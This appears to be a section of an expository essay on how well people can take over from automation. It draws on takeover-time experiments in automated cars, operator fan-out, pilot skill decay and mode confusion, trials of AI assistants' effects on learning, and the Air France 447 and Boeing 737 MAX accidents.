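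In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (2017), the same two researchers, Eriksson and Stanton, measured how long drivers take to resume control when nothing is urgent. In a driving simulator, 26 people handed control to an automated driving feature or took it back when prompted, after either monitoring the system or reading. They were 20 to 52 years old and travelling at 70 miles an hour, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Over to You, Automation* (2017). Drivers with no other task took a median of 4.46 seconds to resume control, with individual times from about 2 seconds to nearly 26. At that speed, a car covers about 140 metres in the median time and about 800 in the longest. Drivers who had been reading were slower, and their times varied more.

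The largest collection of results comes from Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. They combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants in all, which yielded 520 average takeover times, one for each experimental condition. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds and their standard deviation 1.45. The lowest was 0.69 seconds and the highest 19.79, from an experiment in which drivers had a sixty-second countdown. (The 1.45 describes how much the averages differ between experiments. It doesn't describe how much drivers differ within one.)

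Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same study, correlated conditions with takeover times across all the studies, and fitted a statistical model that used both kinds of information. The three analyses agreed on the main points. The model predicts an average takeover time of 2.15 seconds for a typical condition, with automation at Level 3 or above, a sound as the warning, an urgent situation, a visual task that leaves the driver's hands free, and no other traffic to consider. Changing one feature of this condition at a time gives the following.

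| Change to the typical condition | Predicted average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Vibration added to the warning | 1.80 s |
| Other traffic to consider | 2.58 s |
| No sound in the warning | 2.66 s |
| Driver holding a device such as a phone | 2.71 s |
| Low urgency | 3.43 s |

Holding a phone adds about half a second to takeover time here, and an average of 1.33 seconds in direct comparisons within studies. Drivers were about a second faster the second time they took over in an experiment than the first. Age had no consistent effect, which surprised the researchers, since older people process information more slowly. They suggest that takeover time mostly reflects how quickly drivers think they need to act.

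### Why the slow drivers matter

Setting the warning time by the average takeover time would leave a large share of drivers without enough time to take over. *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the University of Southampton's announcement of Eriksson and Stanton's results, makes this point and recommends that designers consider the whole range of times.

Comparing average takeover times can even lead engineers to choose the wrong design. Suppose they are comparing two warnings that each give the driver seven seconds to take over, and that takeover times follow a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses. The first warning has a median takeover time of 3 seconds and a spread (the standard deviation of the logarithm of the time) of 0.3. The second has a shorter median, 2.5 seconds, but a spread of 0.6. The mean times are 3.1 seconds for the first and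 3.0 for the second, so the second looks slightly better. But about 43 drivers in 1,000 would miss the deadline with the second warning, compared with about 2 in 1,000 with the first.

Zhang and colleagues found that the mean and standard deviation of takeover time tend to rise together across experiments, with a correlation of 0.82, so the mean gives some information about the slow drivers. They add that this is not enough to estimate how often cars would crash or to recommend a safe time budget, though regulators have since had to set minimum warning times in law. Accidents may come from takeover times beyond the 99.999th percentile, for example when the driver is asleep. Only one takeover in 100,000 is that slow, so a sample of 4,556 people, even with several takeovers each, would probably include none.

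### Hands on the wheel

Even a driver who meets the deadline may not be in control of the car, because a driver can look at the road, take hold of the controls and switch off the automation without knowing what is in the next lane. In one simulator experiment, 60 people aged 20 to 76 took over after a secondary task had thoroughly distracted them. Ninety per cent had looked at the road within 3 to 4 seconds. It took 6 to 7 seconds for 90 per cent to have their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals, and 7 to 8 seconds for 90 per cent to have switched off the automation.

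The usual criteria for a takeover are just as undemanding. Many studies, following Gold and colleagues, count one as soon as the driver has turned the wheel by two degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way down, so swerving into an occupied lane counts. Zhang and colleagues warn that a short takeover time can be a sign of danger, since several studies found that drivers who were busy or had little time responded quickly but hazardously, with severe braking or steering. Drivers with more time first checked their mirrors and adjusted their seating position, which lengthens the measured time but probably improves the driving that follows.

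So measuring *R* only up to the driver's first touch of the controls makes it too short for the inequality. The measurement should run until the driver can choose an action that suits the situation, which is much harder to observe.

A warning that tells the driver what is happening could shorten that interval, but it also takes time to say. Hsu, DeCastro and colleagues (2025) studied this trade-off for a speaking assistant in *Timing the Message*, allowing about 0.3 seconds per word. "Slow down!" takes 0.6 seconds but may cause the driver to brake hard in front of another car. An eleven-word sentence that tells the driver to ease off and explains that a car is entering from the right takes 3.3 seconds. In their model, the listener can begin to react once the important words have been spoken, before the sentence ends, and responds after a further delay, so the instruction should come before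 the explanation.

Hsu and colleagues trained a program to choose when to speak and how much to say, and tested it on a simulated spacecraft landing, a motorway merge and a shared kitchen. Taking the delays into account raised success rates by over 40 per cent compared with methods that ignored them. But the people in these tests were also simulated, and a language model estimated how much a listener would understand after each word. The researchers left checking those estimates against real listeners to future work. The result supports the arithmetic of the trade-off, but does not measure how long a real driver needs to understand a warning.

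### Simulators and alert volunteers

Only 5 of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed used a real car. Simulators let researchers stage near-collisions safely, but they may distort the times in either direction. People who know they can't be hurt may feel less need to hurry, which would make the measured times too long.

Several other features of the experiments probably make the measured takeover times too short. Volunteers know somebody is watching them, and in most experiments they can guess a takeover is coming. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through more than one condition, and a second takeover is about a second faster than a first. Drivers who could anticipate the request from the traffic or from a regular schedule were about half a second faster than those who couldn't. The average takeover times also exclude drivers who never responded before the simulated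 collision.

Hardly any of the volunteers had spent months in a car that never needed them to take over. A person who has may be asleep, or looking at a phone, as the safety driver was before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Zhang and colleagues think simulators are likely to be right about the direction of an effect, such as a phone in the hand slowing a driver, even where the number of seconds is wrong, but an engineer choosing a time budget needs that number to be right.

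### One operator and several machines

A driver takes over one car, but an operator may be responsible for a whole group of drones, delivery robots or AI agents. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, who study how people work with robots, proposed a measure called fan-out to estimate how many machines one person can handle. It uses two times. Neglect time is how long a machine goes on working acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to set it right again. Then

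fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time.

If a robot can work alone for 50 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, one operator can handle six robots, which is a fan-out of 6. The operator spends 10 seconds with each robot in turn and returns to the first after a minute, just as it needs help again.

This assumes that the robots take turns. Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies the control of uncrewed aircraft, and her colleagues added the time machines spend waiting for the operator. A machine may wait while the operator deals with others. It may also wait because the operator has lost track of it and either hasn't noticed that it needs help or must first work out what it was doing.

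Suppose each of the six robots can wait at most 25 seconds after raising an alarm before it does damage. If two raise alarms together, the operator finishes with the second after 20 seconds, which is in time. If three do, the operator finishes with the third after 30 seconds, which is 5 seconds too late, despite working quickly and making no mistakes. If the operator also needs 5 seconds on each visit to recall what the robot was doing, each visit takes 15 seconds. The operator then finishes too late even when only two robots raise alarms together, and fan-out falls from 6 to about 4.

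Formal measures of power keep rising as robots are added, even when the operator's control falls. If each robot has eight reliable commands with distinct outcomes, and the robots work independently, six robots give the operator 48 commands and 18 bits of empowerment. A seventh adds eight commands and 3 bits. But six robots already take up all the operator's time, so the seventh gets attention only when another is neglected. If a shared fault stops all seven at once, the last one waits a minute for the operator.

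## Experiments on lost skill and on losing track of the machine

The volunteers in the takeover experiments knew how to drive, and most had let go of the wheel only minutes earlier. Someone who has supervised a machine for months may fail to take over for other reasons, such as having lost the skill or never having learned it. A skilled person may have lost track of what the machine is doing, and someone who has followed it closely may still accept its bad advice. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, point out that fading skill, losing track and deferring to the machine are different problems. Practice may restore a faded skill, for example, but a pilot who has practiced may still not know which mode the autopilot is in.

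Failed takeovers look much the same whatever their cause, so an experiment's design determines which explanations it can support. Researchers need some evidence that a person once had a skill before they can say it decayed. To show that automation prevented learning, they need to compare beginners who used it with beginners who did not.

### Taking over after a spell of watching

Mica Endsley is an engineer known for her work on situation awareness, which means knowing the relevant facts, understanding them and foreseeing what comes next. In 1995 she and Esin Kiris gave people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that recommends decisions from stored rules. Some made every decision themselves, some shared the work with the program to varying degrees, and some only watched it decide. Then the program failed, and everyone had to continue without it.

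The people who had been watching took longer to decide than those who had been deciding all along, though the delay was smaller for people who had shared the work. When Endsley and Kiris tested what participants knew about the situation, those who had used automation still had the basic facts but understood less well what the facts meant for the task. Poor awareness was associated with slow decisions. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the change from active to passive processing was the most likely cause.

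Automation had lengthened *R*, the time required, in the inequality *R* + *L* ≤ *B*. This happened within a single experiment, which left little time for skills to fade, so the better explanation is that operators lost track of the machine.

It also matters which part of the task the machine takes over. Endsley and David Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) compared ways of dividing a simulated control task between person and computer, using thirty participants and several automation failures. While the computer worked, people gained most from having it carry out the actions, but those who had this help recovered worst when it failed. Having the computer choose among the options reduced people's workload and improved their awareness, but raised performance only slightly. Performance was worse when person and computer drew up the list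 of options together than when either did so alone. Adding the computer's suggestions to the operator's own may therefore lead to worse decisions, even though it can lengthen the list of options.

Participants in such experiments learn the task for the occasion, so the results say little about people who have done a job for decades.

### What airline pilots keep and what slips

Airline pilots are the best-studied group of this kind. Their licences require them to be able to fly by hand, but on most flights a computer does the flying. An autopilot moves the controls, a flight director shows which way to steer, and a flight management computer follows a route the crew has entered.

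Research on how pilots forget began before these systems were common. In 1971 Richard Mengelkoch, Jack Adams and Charles Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them from flying for four months and then tested them. The pilots could still scan the instruments and move the controls surprisingly well, but their ability to remember procedures, picture the aircraft's position and do mental arithmetic had declined significantly. Because the same pilots were tested before and after the break, the decline is direct evidence of lost skill.

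In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked whether automation has the same effect on pilots who fly all the time. Sixteen Boeing 747-400 pilots, with an average of 17,844 flying hours, volunteered to fly an arrival, an approach and a missed approach (an abandoned landing) in a simulator with varying amounts of automation. All sixteen had practised hand-flying thoroughly in their first training, but only two said they ever switched off both the autopilot and the flight director to keep in practice.

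The pilots' hand-flying was a little rusty but mostly sound. During the arrival, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude on 5 of 48 occasions with the automation off, compared with 1 of 48 on autopilot. They drifted off course once in 48. Casner and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the levels of automation in that phase.

Navigating without the flight management computer went much worse. The pilots had to use older radio beacons, something none of them had practised recently. Fifteen of the sixteen tuned the beacon correctly and fifteen flew to it, so they had not forgotten how to work the equipment, but they failed to keep track of where they were and what came next. Four never set the final approach course printed on their chart. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, three descended below the permitted minimum, and six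 flew the wrong heading afterwards. Only one pilot got through all three phases without any of these errors.

Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the system that normally identifies instrument faults, then introduced three such faults. Sixteen pilots faced each fault, and they responded as follows.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | Consequence |
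|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their altitude |
| Heading indicator skewed | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
| All airspeed readings false | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 came close to a stall |

Almost every pilot noticed each fault, so the difficulty was working out what it meant and what to do. When the control column shook to warn of a stall, fourteen pilots lowered the nose, but only five added thrust. Half of them set off the warning four or more times before they resolved the problem. Pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that such practice may cover only a few familiar failures, which was also Bainbridge's worry about simulators.

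About every two minutes, the experimenters asked pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20 per cent of the time when the computer was navigating and 5 per cent when they were doing it themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues interpret this to mean that pilots who follow the computer's work closely keep their skills. But it could also mean that weaker pilots' minds wander more easily, and with sixteen people the true correlation with navigation errors could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.1 and 0.8.

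The experiment also had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, and nobody had tested these sixteen pilots earlier in their careers. It is reasonable to infer that they had lost some skill, since all of them reported thorough early training in navigating by beacon, but the experiment did not measure the loss.

### Fine control and recent practice

German researchers have found larger losses in hand-flying than Casner did. For *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014), a European airline picked pilots at random and scheduled the experiment as part of their work, to avoid volunteers, who tend to be the more skilled pilots. Two of the chosen pilots fell ill, and volunteers replaced them. Near the end of a simulated flight, the autopilot and flight director failed, and the pilot had to follow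 the radio guidance down to the runway by hand.

The study compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. The captains had flown an average of 15,020 hours, compared with 3,374 for the first officers. But they had made only 3.4 landings in the previous thirty days, compared with 16.6 for the first officers, because long-haul crews rarely land. Seven captains and two first officers strayed beyond the limits of the licensing test at least once. The captains' average deviation, measured continuously, was more than twice the first officers' both sideways and vertically. The correlation between group and error was 0.73 sideways and 0.74 vertically, which is very large.

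The captains were also twenty years older and flew a heavier aircraft, so this comparison alone cannot isolate the effect of practice. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hörmann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected pilots, divided into four groups by rank and by long-haul or short-haul flying. The long-haul pilots flew less accurately. Recent flying predicted accuracy better than total experience or time since flight school, as Gan and Gan also report. In Britain, Arranju Ebbatson had already found that flying in the few weeks before the test mattered more than total career hours. Haslbeck and Hörmann recommend extra manual training for long-haul crews, or schedules that mix in short flights.

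These results conflict with Casner's less than they seem to. Casner and colleagues counted a pilot as off course only when the needle reached the end of its scale, while the German team measured every deviation and applied the stricter licensing limit. The same pilot could easily count as competent in Casner's study and rusty in the German one. Which standard matters depends on how much room for error an emergency leaves.

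Pilots do not reliably judge how much skill they have lost. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres on instruments alone, and they performed below the standard for an airline transport licence. According to Haslbeck and colleagues, the pilots had also rated their skills higher than the test showed. A designer who asks operators whether they could take over may therefore get overly optimistic answers.

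### Modes that pilots did not know were active

A mode is a setting that changes what a control does. In some aircraft, pilots use the same dial to enter a rate of descent in one mode and an angle of descent in another. Endsley's lecture slides list the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 at Strasbourg as a possible case of confusing the two, in which the crew set a descent of 3,300 feet a minute when they meant 3.3 degrees. The flight computer can also change modes by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a target altitude.

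Nadine Sarter and David Woods ran the best-known simulator studies of such confusions. *Pilot Interaction With Cockpit Automation II* (1994) describes a simulated flight that presented twenty experienced airline pilots with events chosen to reveal what they believed the flight management system was doing. The pilots could make the system work in standard situations, but gaps in their understanding appeared when something unusual happened and they had little time. Haslbeck and colleagues, discussing the study, mention events that require the pilot to step in, such as losing the radio signal that marks the glide path.

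In *Team Play with a Powerful and Independent Agent* (2000), Sarter and Woods then had eighteen pilots fly a full simulated mission in the more autonomous Airbus A320. Mode errors and "automation surprises" still occurred, and pilots had more opportunities than in earlier aircraft to intervene late or not at all when the automation acted on its own. Sarter and Woods attribute the problem to poor coordination between crew and machine rather than to careless pilots.

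The A320's cockpit displays the active mode, so these pilots could have read it. In 2007 Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tracked the eyes of twenty 747-400 pilots during a simulated flight to see whether pilots check the mode display. The pilots looked at basic readings such as speed and altitude far more than at the mode display. They often did not check that a mode they had selected was active, or notice that the system had changed modes. Sometimes they looked at the display but did not work out what the mode would make the aircraft do.

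The mode was opaque to these pilots even though the panel displayed it, so an empowerment score based on what the screen shows would overstate their control. The researchers deliberately chose awkward events, so the studies show how pilots cope with them but not how often they arise on ordinary flights.

In Casner's experiment, pilots also missed 12 of 32 speed targets during the missed approach when they steered by hand but left the flight director and automatic throttle on. The same pilots missed 2 of 32 with everything off. Casner and colleagues think this busy phase may have overwhelmed the pilots' scanning and control skills. Similar errors during the arrival led them to suspect that pilots did not fully understand how the automatic throttle behaves without the autopilot. Partial automation gives crews another option, but these pilots flew worse with it than with less help.

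### Whether more automation costs more when it fails

Endsley's experiments suggested that, in general, the more a machine does, the worse people perform when it stops. Linda Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues tested this in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They ranked the systems in each experiment by *degree of automation*, which rises when a machine takes over a later stage of the task (deciding or acting, rather than gathering or analysing information) or does more of the work within a stage.

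As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, though the effect on workload was weaker. Situation awareness and performance after the automation failed got worse. These declines were most likely when automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. Wickens and others call this pattern the lumberjack effect, comparing a higher degree of automation to a taller tree, which falls harder.

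A hypothetical case shows why average performance can hide the effect. Suppose operators of a simple system complete 95 per cent of tasks while it works and 80 per cent when it fails. With a more automated system, they complete 99 per cent while it works but only 50 per cent when it fails. The second system has the better average unless it fails in more than about 12 per cent of tasks. Few designers would keep a system that failed so often, so a comparison of averages would nearly always favour the second. But if failing a task during a breakdown kills people and failing a routine task wastes a few minutes, the first system could easily be the better choice.

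Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubt that the trade-off between automation's benefits and operators' readiness holds outside the laboratory. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they tested for it with professional operators in a realistic nuclear control-room simulator and did not find it. Much of the earlier evidence came from people who had only just learned simplified tasks. Nuclear operators have years of training, written procedures and colleagues in the same room, any of which might protect them when a system fails. If so, a designer who limits automation to keep operators ready could lose its benefits without making them any readier.

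Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied the same year in *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They accepted that the degree of automation (DOA) made no difference in the control-room study but denied that the study had properly tested their claim.

A proper test would need automation that clearly helps while it works, since the claim is about the harm that comes with that help. It would also need a failure that forces operators to work without the automation, and enough operators to detect an effect. If an experiment compares two groups of ten and the true difference is half a standard deviation, an ordinary significance test will detect it less than one time in five. Licensed nuclear operators are scarce, so a null result from a control room is weaker evidence against the claim than one from a laboratory study with hundreds of students.

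Neither side has shown that the other is wrong. The meta-analysis gives good reason to expect a trade-off when people new to a task supervise automation that makes decisions. The size of the trade-off is uncertain for experienced crews, but Casner's very experienced pilots still had trouble when they lost the computers' help. A single simulator session might also miss trouble like theirs, which builds up over years.

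Gan and Gan model how that could happen in an organisation that chooses rationally. A better automatic checker makes human skill less useful while the checker works, so the organisation pays for less practice. In their numerical illustration, staff detect 99.3 per cent of errors with the best checker and 86.8 per cent with the worst, as long as the checker works. The organisation with the best checker keeps up no routine practice, and when the checker first fails, its staff detect only 21.5 per cent of errors, compared with 75 per cent in the organisation with the worst checker. These figures come from assumed values, not a real workplace, though Gan and Gan note that endoscopists' detection rates fell after their clinics began using AI.

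In the model, retraining people once a problem appears may come too late. If training takes four periods to take effect and people lose 10 per cent of their skill each period, an organisation that always needs 1 unit of skill must start with 1.37 units.

### Skills that beginners never acquire

Every pilot in Casner's study had learned to fly by hand before letting a computer do the work. Casner and colleagues warn that their results depend on this early mastery and may not hold if airlines train new pilots differently. Medical educators use the term "never-skilling" for trainees who rely on AI from the start and so never develop the skill, according to *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026). A refresher course could not restore the skill in these trainees because they never had it.

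Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised experiment in which 52 programmers had to learn Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. All had at least a year's experience with Python, but none had used Trio. They had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks. Half worked unaided, and half could use a chat assistant running OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

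The group with the assistant averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the group without it 67 per cent, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the work. Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations, though with 26 people in each group, the true figure could plausibly be as low as 0.2 or as high as 1.3. The assisted group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

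The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The unaided programmers had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned. Finding errors is also what a person supervising an AI programmer most needs to do.

Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin used screen recordings to sort users into six groups by how they worked. People who had the assistant write all the code averaged 39 per cent, and people who relied on it repeatedly to fix or check their work averaged 24 per cent. Those who asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves averaged 65 per cent, about the same as the unaided group. The two people who had it generate code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86 per cent. But the groups had between two and seven members. Participants also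 chose how to work, so more capable or more curious programmers may have asked better questions and might have scored well anyway.

The experiment has other limits. The quiz immediately followed the tasks, so it did not measure how much people remembered later. GPT-4o was an old model by the time the results appeared. Chat assistants also require more effort from their users than AI agents that write and run code on their own. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to leave people with even less knowledge, but they did not test any.

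Such trials are also hard to run. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about 25 per cent still did. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform where they could record participants' screens. If participants in other studies cheat similarly, those studies will tend to understate the effect of AI help, whether positive or negative.

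*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews this trial and others, including those of Bastani and colleagues, Contractor and Reyes, Liu and colleagues, and Barcaui. A September 2026 study by Christian Bergh and colleagues, which Stanford SCALE summarises in a catalogue of education research, adds a group of programming students. The table compares the scores of people who had used an assistant, when working without it, with the scores of people who had not used one.

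| Study | Participants | Later score without the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, chatbot that gave answers | About 1,000 secondary-school students across the whole trial | 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues, chatbot that gave hints | The same trial | No detectable difference |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 people | 0.27 standard deviations higher, with most of the gain lasting a week |
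| Liu and colleagues | 1,222 people across several trials | About 0.42 standard deviations lower |
| Barcaui | 120 people | 11 percentage points lower after 45 days |
| Bergh and colleagues | Programming students | 39% against 52% after 48 hours |

People often did much better while they had the help. In Bastani's trial, students with the answer-giving chatbot did 48 per cent better on practice problems than students without a chatbot, and those with the hint-giving one did 127 per cent better. Bergh's students scored 89 per cent on the coding task with ChatGPT and 69 per cent without it. A manager who looked only at the work produced would see an improvement in both cases.

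The table doesn't show that AI help always prevents learning. Fan concludes that the effect on unaided ability ranges from clearly negative to clearly positive, depending on either how the assistant gives help or how much of the thinking people do themselves. In Liu's trials, the loss was mostly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. In Contractor and Reyes's study, people who used the assistant to explain ideas gained most, while those who had it write text lost their gains once they no longer had it. Another trial, with 968 people, reversed the usual roles by having people practise empathic conversation while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations.

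Only some of this evidence is causal. Bastani's trial randomly assigned students to a chatbot that gave answers or one that gave hints, so the type of chatbot explains the difference between them. In the other comparisons, people chose how to use the assistant, and Fan points out that stronger or more motivated learners may have chosen the better way. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has the same problem. In its logic-puzzle experiment, cheaper access led people to ask for AI help more often, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone.

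Earlier experiments with weaker tools were more encouraging. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners at coding camps in Canada worked faster and better with an AI code generator, and did no worse when they later worked without it.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers a longer period, tracking 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. It looks for signs of reliance on AI in their practice records. Ordinary users with stronger signs of reliance improved more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among users on the rosters of two elite contests. The elite competitors may use AI to support their practice while others use it as a replacement, but the study is observational and can't rule out other differences between the groups.

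Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that users of AI agents may never develop the knowledge they would need to take over. The trials make this plausible for people who let an assistant do the work, but they tested learners with quizzes and exams, within minutes or weeks, and did not put anyone in charge of an agent that then went wrong. An airline can check when a pilot last landed by hand. An employer has no earlier unaided performance to check for a programmer who has always worked with an assistant, and would have to test the programmer without the assistant.

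## Accident investigations: options that existed and went unused

Flight recorders, vehicle data and server logs often let accident investigators work out, to the second, what an operator was able to do, what the displays showed and what the operator did. In four well-documented cases, the people in charge had an option that would probably have prevented the disaster or made it smaller. The cases are an airliner lost over the Atlantic in 2009, the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, a self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian, and a trading firm that lost $460 million in one morning.

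### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the sea, killing all 228 people on board. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report in 2012, after searchers had recovered the flight recorders from the seabed. At about 2 a.m. the captain left two co-pilots in charge. Ten minutes later, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the readings became wrong. The autopilot and automatic throttle disconnected, and the flight controls switched to alternate law, a mode in which the computers give less protection against a stall.

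An aircraft stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which its wings meet the air, becomes so steep that the wings lose much of their lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. The engines and controls still responded to the crew, who had 4 minutes and 23 seconds before the aircraft hit the water.

| Time before impact | What the pilots could do | What they could know | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
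| 4 min 23 s | Hold pitch and thrust steady by hand | The autopilot had disconnected and the speed readings had collapsed | The co-pilot in the right seat took over and raised the nose |
| 3 min 52 s | Lower the nose and regain speed | The left-hand speed display was correct again, but the standby display was not | He had lowered the nose somewhat, at his colleague's urging |
| 3 min 37 s | Lower the nose | The stall warning was sounding continuously | He selected take-off thrust and raised the nose |
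| 2 min 46 s | Lower the nose | The stall warning had stopped and the speed readings were invalid, but the aircraft was falling at 10,000 feet a minute | The captain came back, and the co-pilot held the nose up for about 30 seconds |
| About 2 min 10 s | Keep the nose down | The speed readings and the stall warning came back | He pushed the nose down, but too little to end the stall |

The crew had enough time by the standards of the takeover experiments. The continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot was lost, and the left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds.

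The pilots of Air France 447 lacked the skill of flying without speed readings, which can be done safely by holding a known pitch and thrust. The aircraft had been cruising with its nose about 2.5 degrees up, and within ten seconds the co-pilot raised it to 11 degrees. The aircraft climbed 3,000 feet and lost speed. The BEA, the French investigation agency, listed these inputs among the causes, along with the crew's failure to connect the lost readings with the procedure for that fault.

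Long-haul crews rarely fly by hand at cruising altitude. The high-altitude exercises the BEA lists for the captain date from courses he took in the 1990s. He had practised flying with unreliable speed readings in a simulator within the previous two training seasons, but he was out of the cockpit for the first minute and a half of the emergency. The co-pilot in the left seat had 6,547 flying hours but had made only two landings in the previous thirty days, fewer than the long-haul captains in Haslbeck's study averaged.

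The aircraft's state was also hard to read. The stall warning stopped when the measured speeds became invalid, even though the aircraft was still deep in the stall. When the co-pilot at last pushed the nose down, which was the correct action, the speeds became valid and the warning started again. An empowerment score based on what the crew could hear would count this as influence, because the sound depended on what the pilot did with the stick. But a pilot who took silence as a sign of safety would use that influence to choose the wrong action. Nobody can now establish whether the co-pilot interpreted the silence that way.

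The misleading warning cannot explain the whole accident, because it had first sounded correctly for 54 seconds while the pilot kept the nose up. Lack of skill was probably the main cause of the stall, and the misleading warning probably helped prolong it. The records don't show whether the co-pilots had lost the skill or never properly acquired it.

Poor display design also contributed to the accident. Fault messages appeared one after another on a central screen, and the other co-pilot read them out in a disorganised way. None of the messages directly identified the blocked probes. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the BEA thought the messages did not let the crew diagnose the problem quickly.

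### The Boeing 737 MAX

The NTSB drew that comparison in a report on two later crashes. Boeing had given the 737 MAX larger engines, which tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. To compensate, it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS acted only when a pilot was flying by hand, the flaps were retracted and a sensor showed a high angle of attack.

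Pilots could stop or reverse the tail's movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS moved the tail again five seconds later. They could stop MCAS for good with two cut-out switches on the control stand, but these also disconnected the electric switches on the wheel, so pilots then had to adjust the tail by hand.

In the NTSB's account, the two crashes and an earlier flight all began with the same kind of fault, a left-hand sensor that read much too high, so the three flights can be compared.

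| | Lion Air, the day before the crash | Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two sensors | About 20° | About 20° | About 59° |
| Warnings | Shaking control column, speed and altitude disagreement alerts | The same | The same, with a master caution alert |
| First nose-down movement | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 9 seconds |
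| Cut-out switches | Used after several movements, reversed once, then left in cut-out | Not used | Used early, then apparently reversed |
| Outcome | The aircraft landed | 189 people died | 157 people died |

The crew of Lion Air 610 used their control-wheel switches to counter the tail movements commanded by MCAS, an automatic flight-control system. They also extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which should have kept MCAS from acting, then retracted them. MCAS moved the tail more than 20 times in the next six minutes, and the pilots did not fully counter the last few movements. They had found a way to stop MCAS by extending the flaps, but this was a side effect of the design, and they had no way of knowing why it worked.

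The pilots had not learned about MCAS in training. According to GlobalSpec's *Human error, lax reporting and MCAS all contributed to fatal Boeing crash*, Indonesian investigators found that the lack of guidance on MCAS in manuals and training made it harder for crews to respond. A cockpit alert meant to show that the two sensors disagreed had also not been properly enabled.

The day before Lion Air 610 crashed, another crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem and halt MCAS, according to the Indian news site ThePrint. The pilots of Lion Air 610 had at least eight minutes after the first nose-down movement, so time alone doesn't explain why one flight landed and the other crashed. The second crew didn't correctly understand the machine's opaque state, and this was the decisive gap.

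Boeing had assumed that this gap would not matter. According to ThePrint, the company expected pilots to recognise the failure in one second and react in three more. The successful crew took 55 times as long. AirlineRatings, an aviation website, reports that the three-second figure followed guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator.

According to the NTSB's report, Boeing's engineers rated each possible failure by severity, and the rating determined how much protection the system needed. They rated an unwanted MCAS activation "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", because they assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement of the tail, counter it at once and follow the procedure they had memorised.

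Boeing tested the assumption with pilots in a simulator, but the engineers only moved the tail and did not simulate the faulty sensor that might cause it to move. The test pilots felt the nose drop and saw the trim wheel turn, but they did not have the shaking control column and conflicting speed and altitude readings that the crews of all three flights had. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots' responses. In terms of the inequality, Boeing had measured *R* for pilots with one symptom to interpret and applied the result to pilots with five or six.

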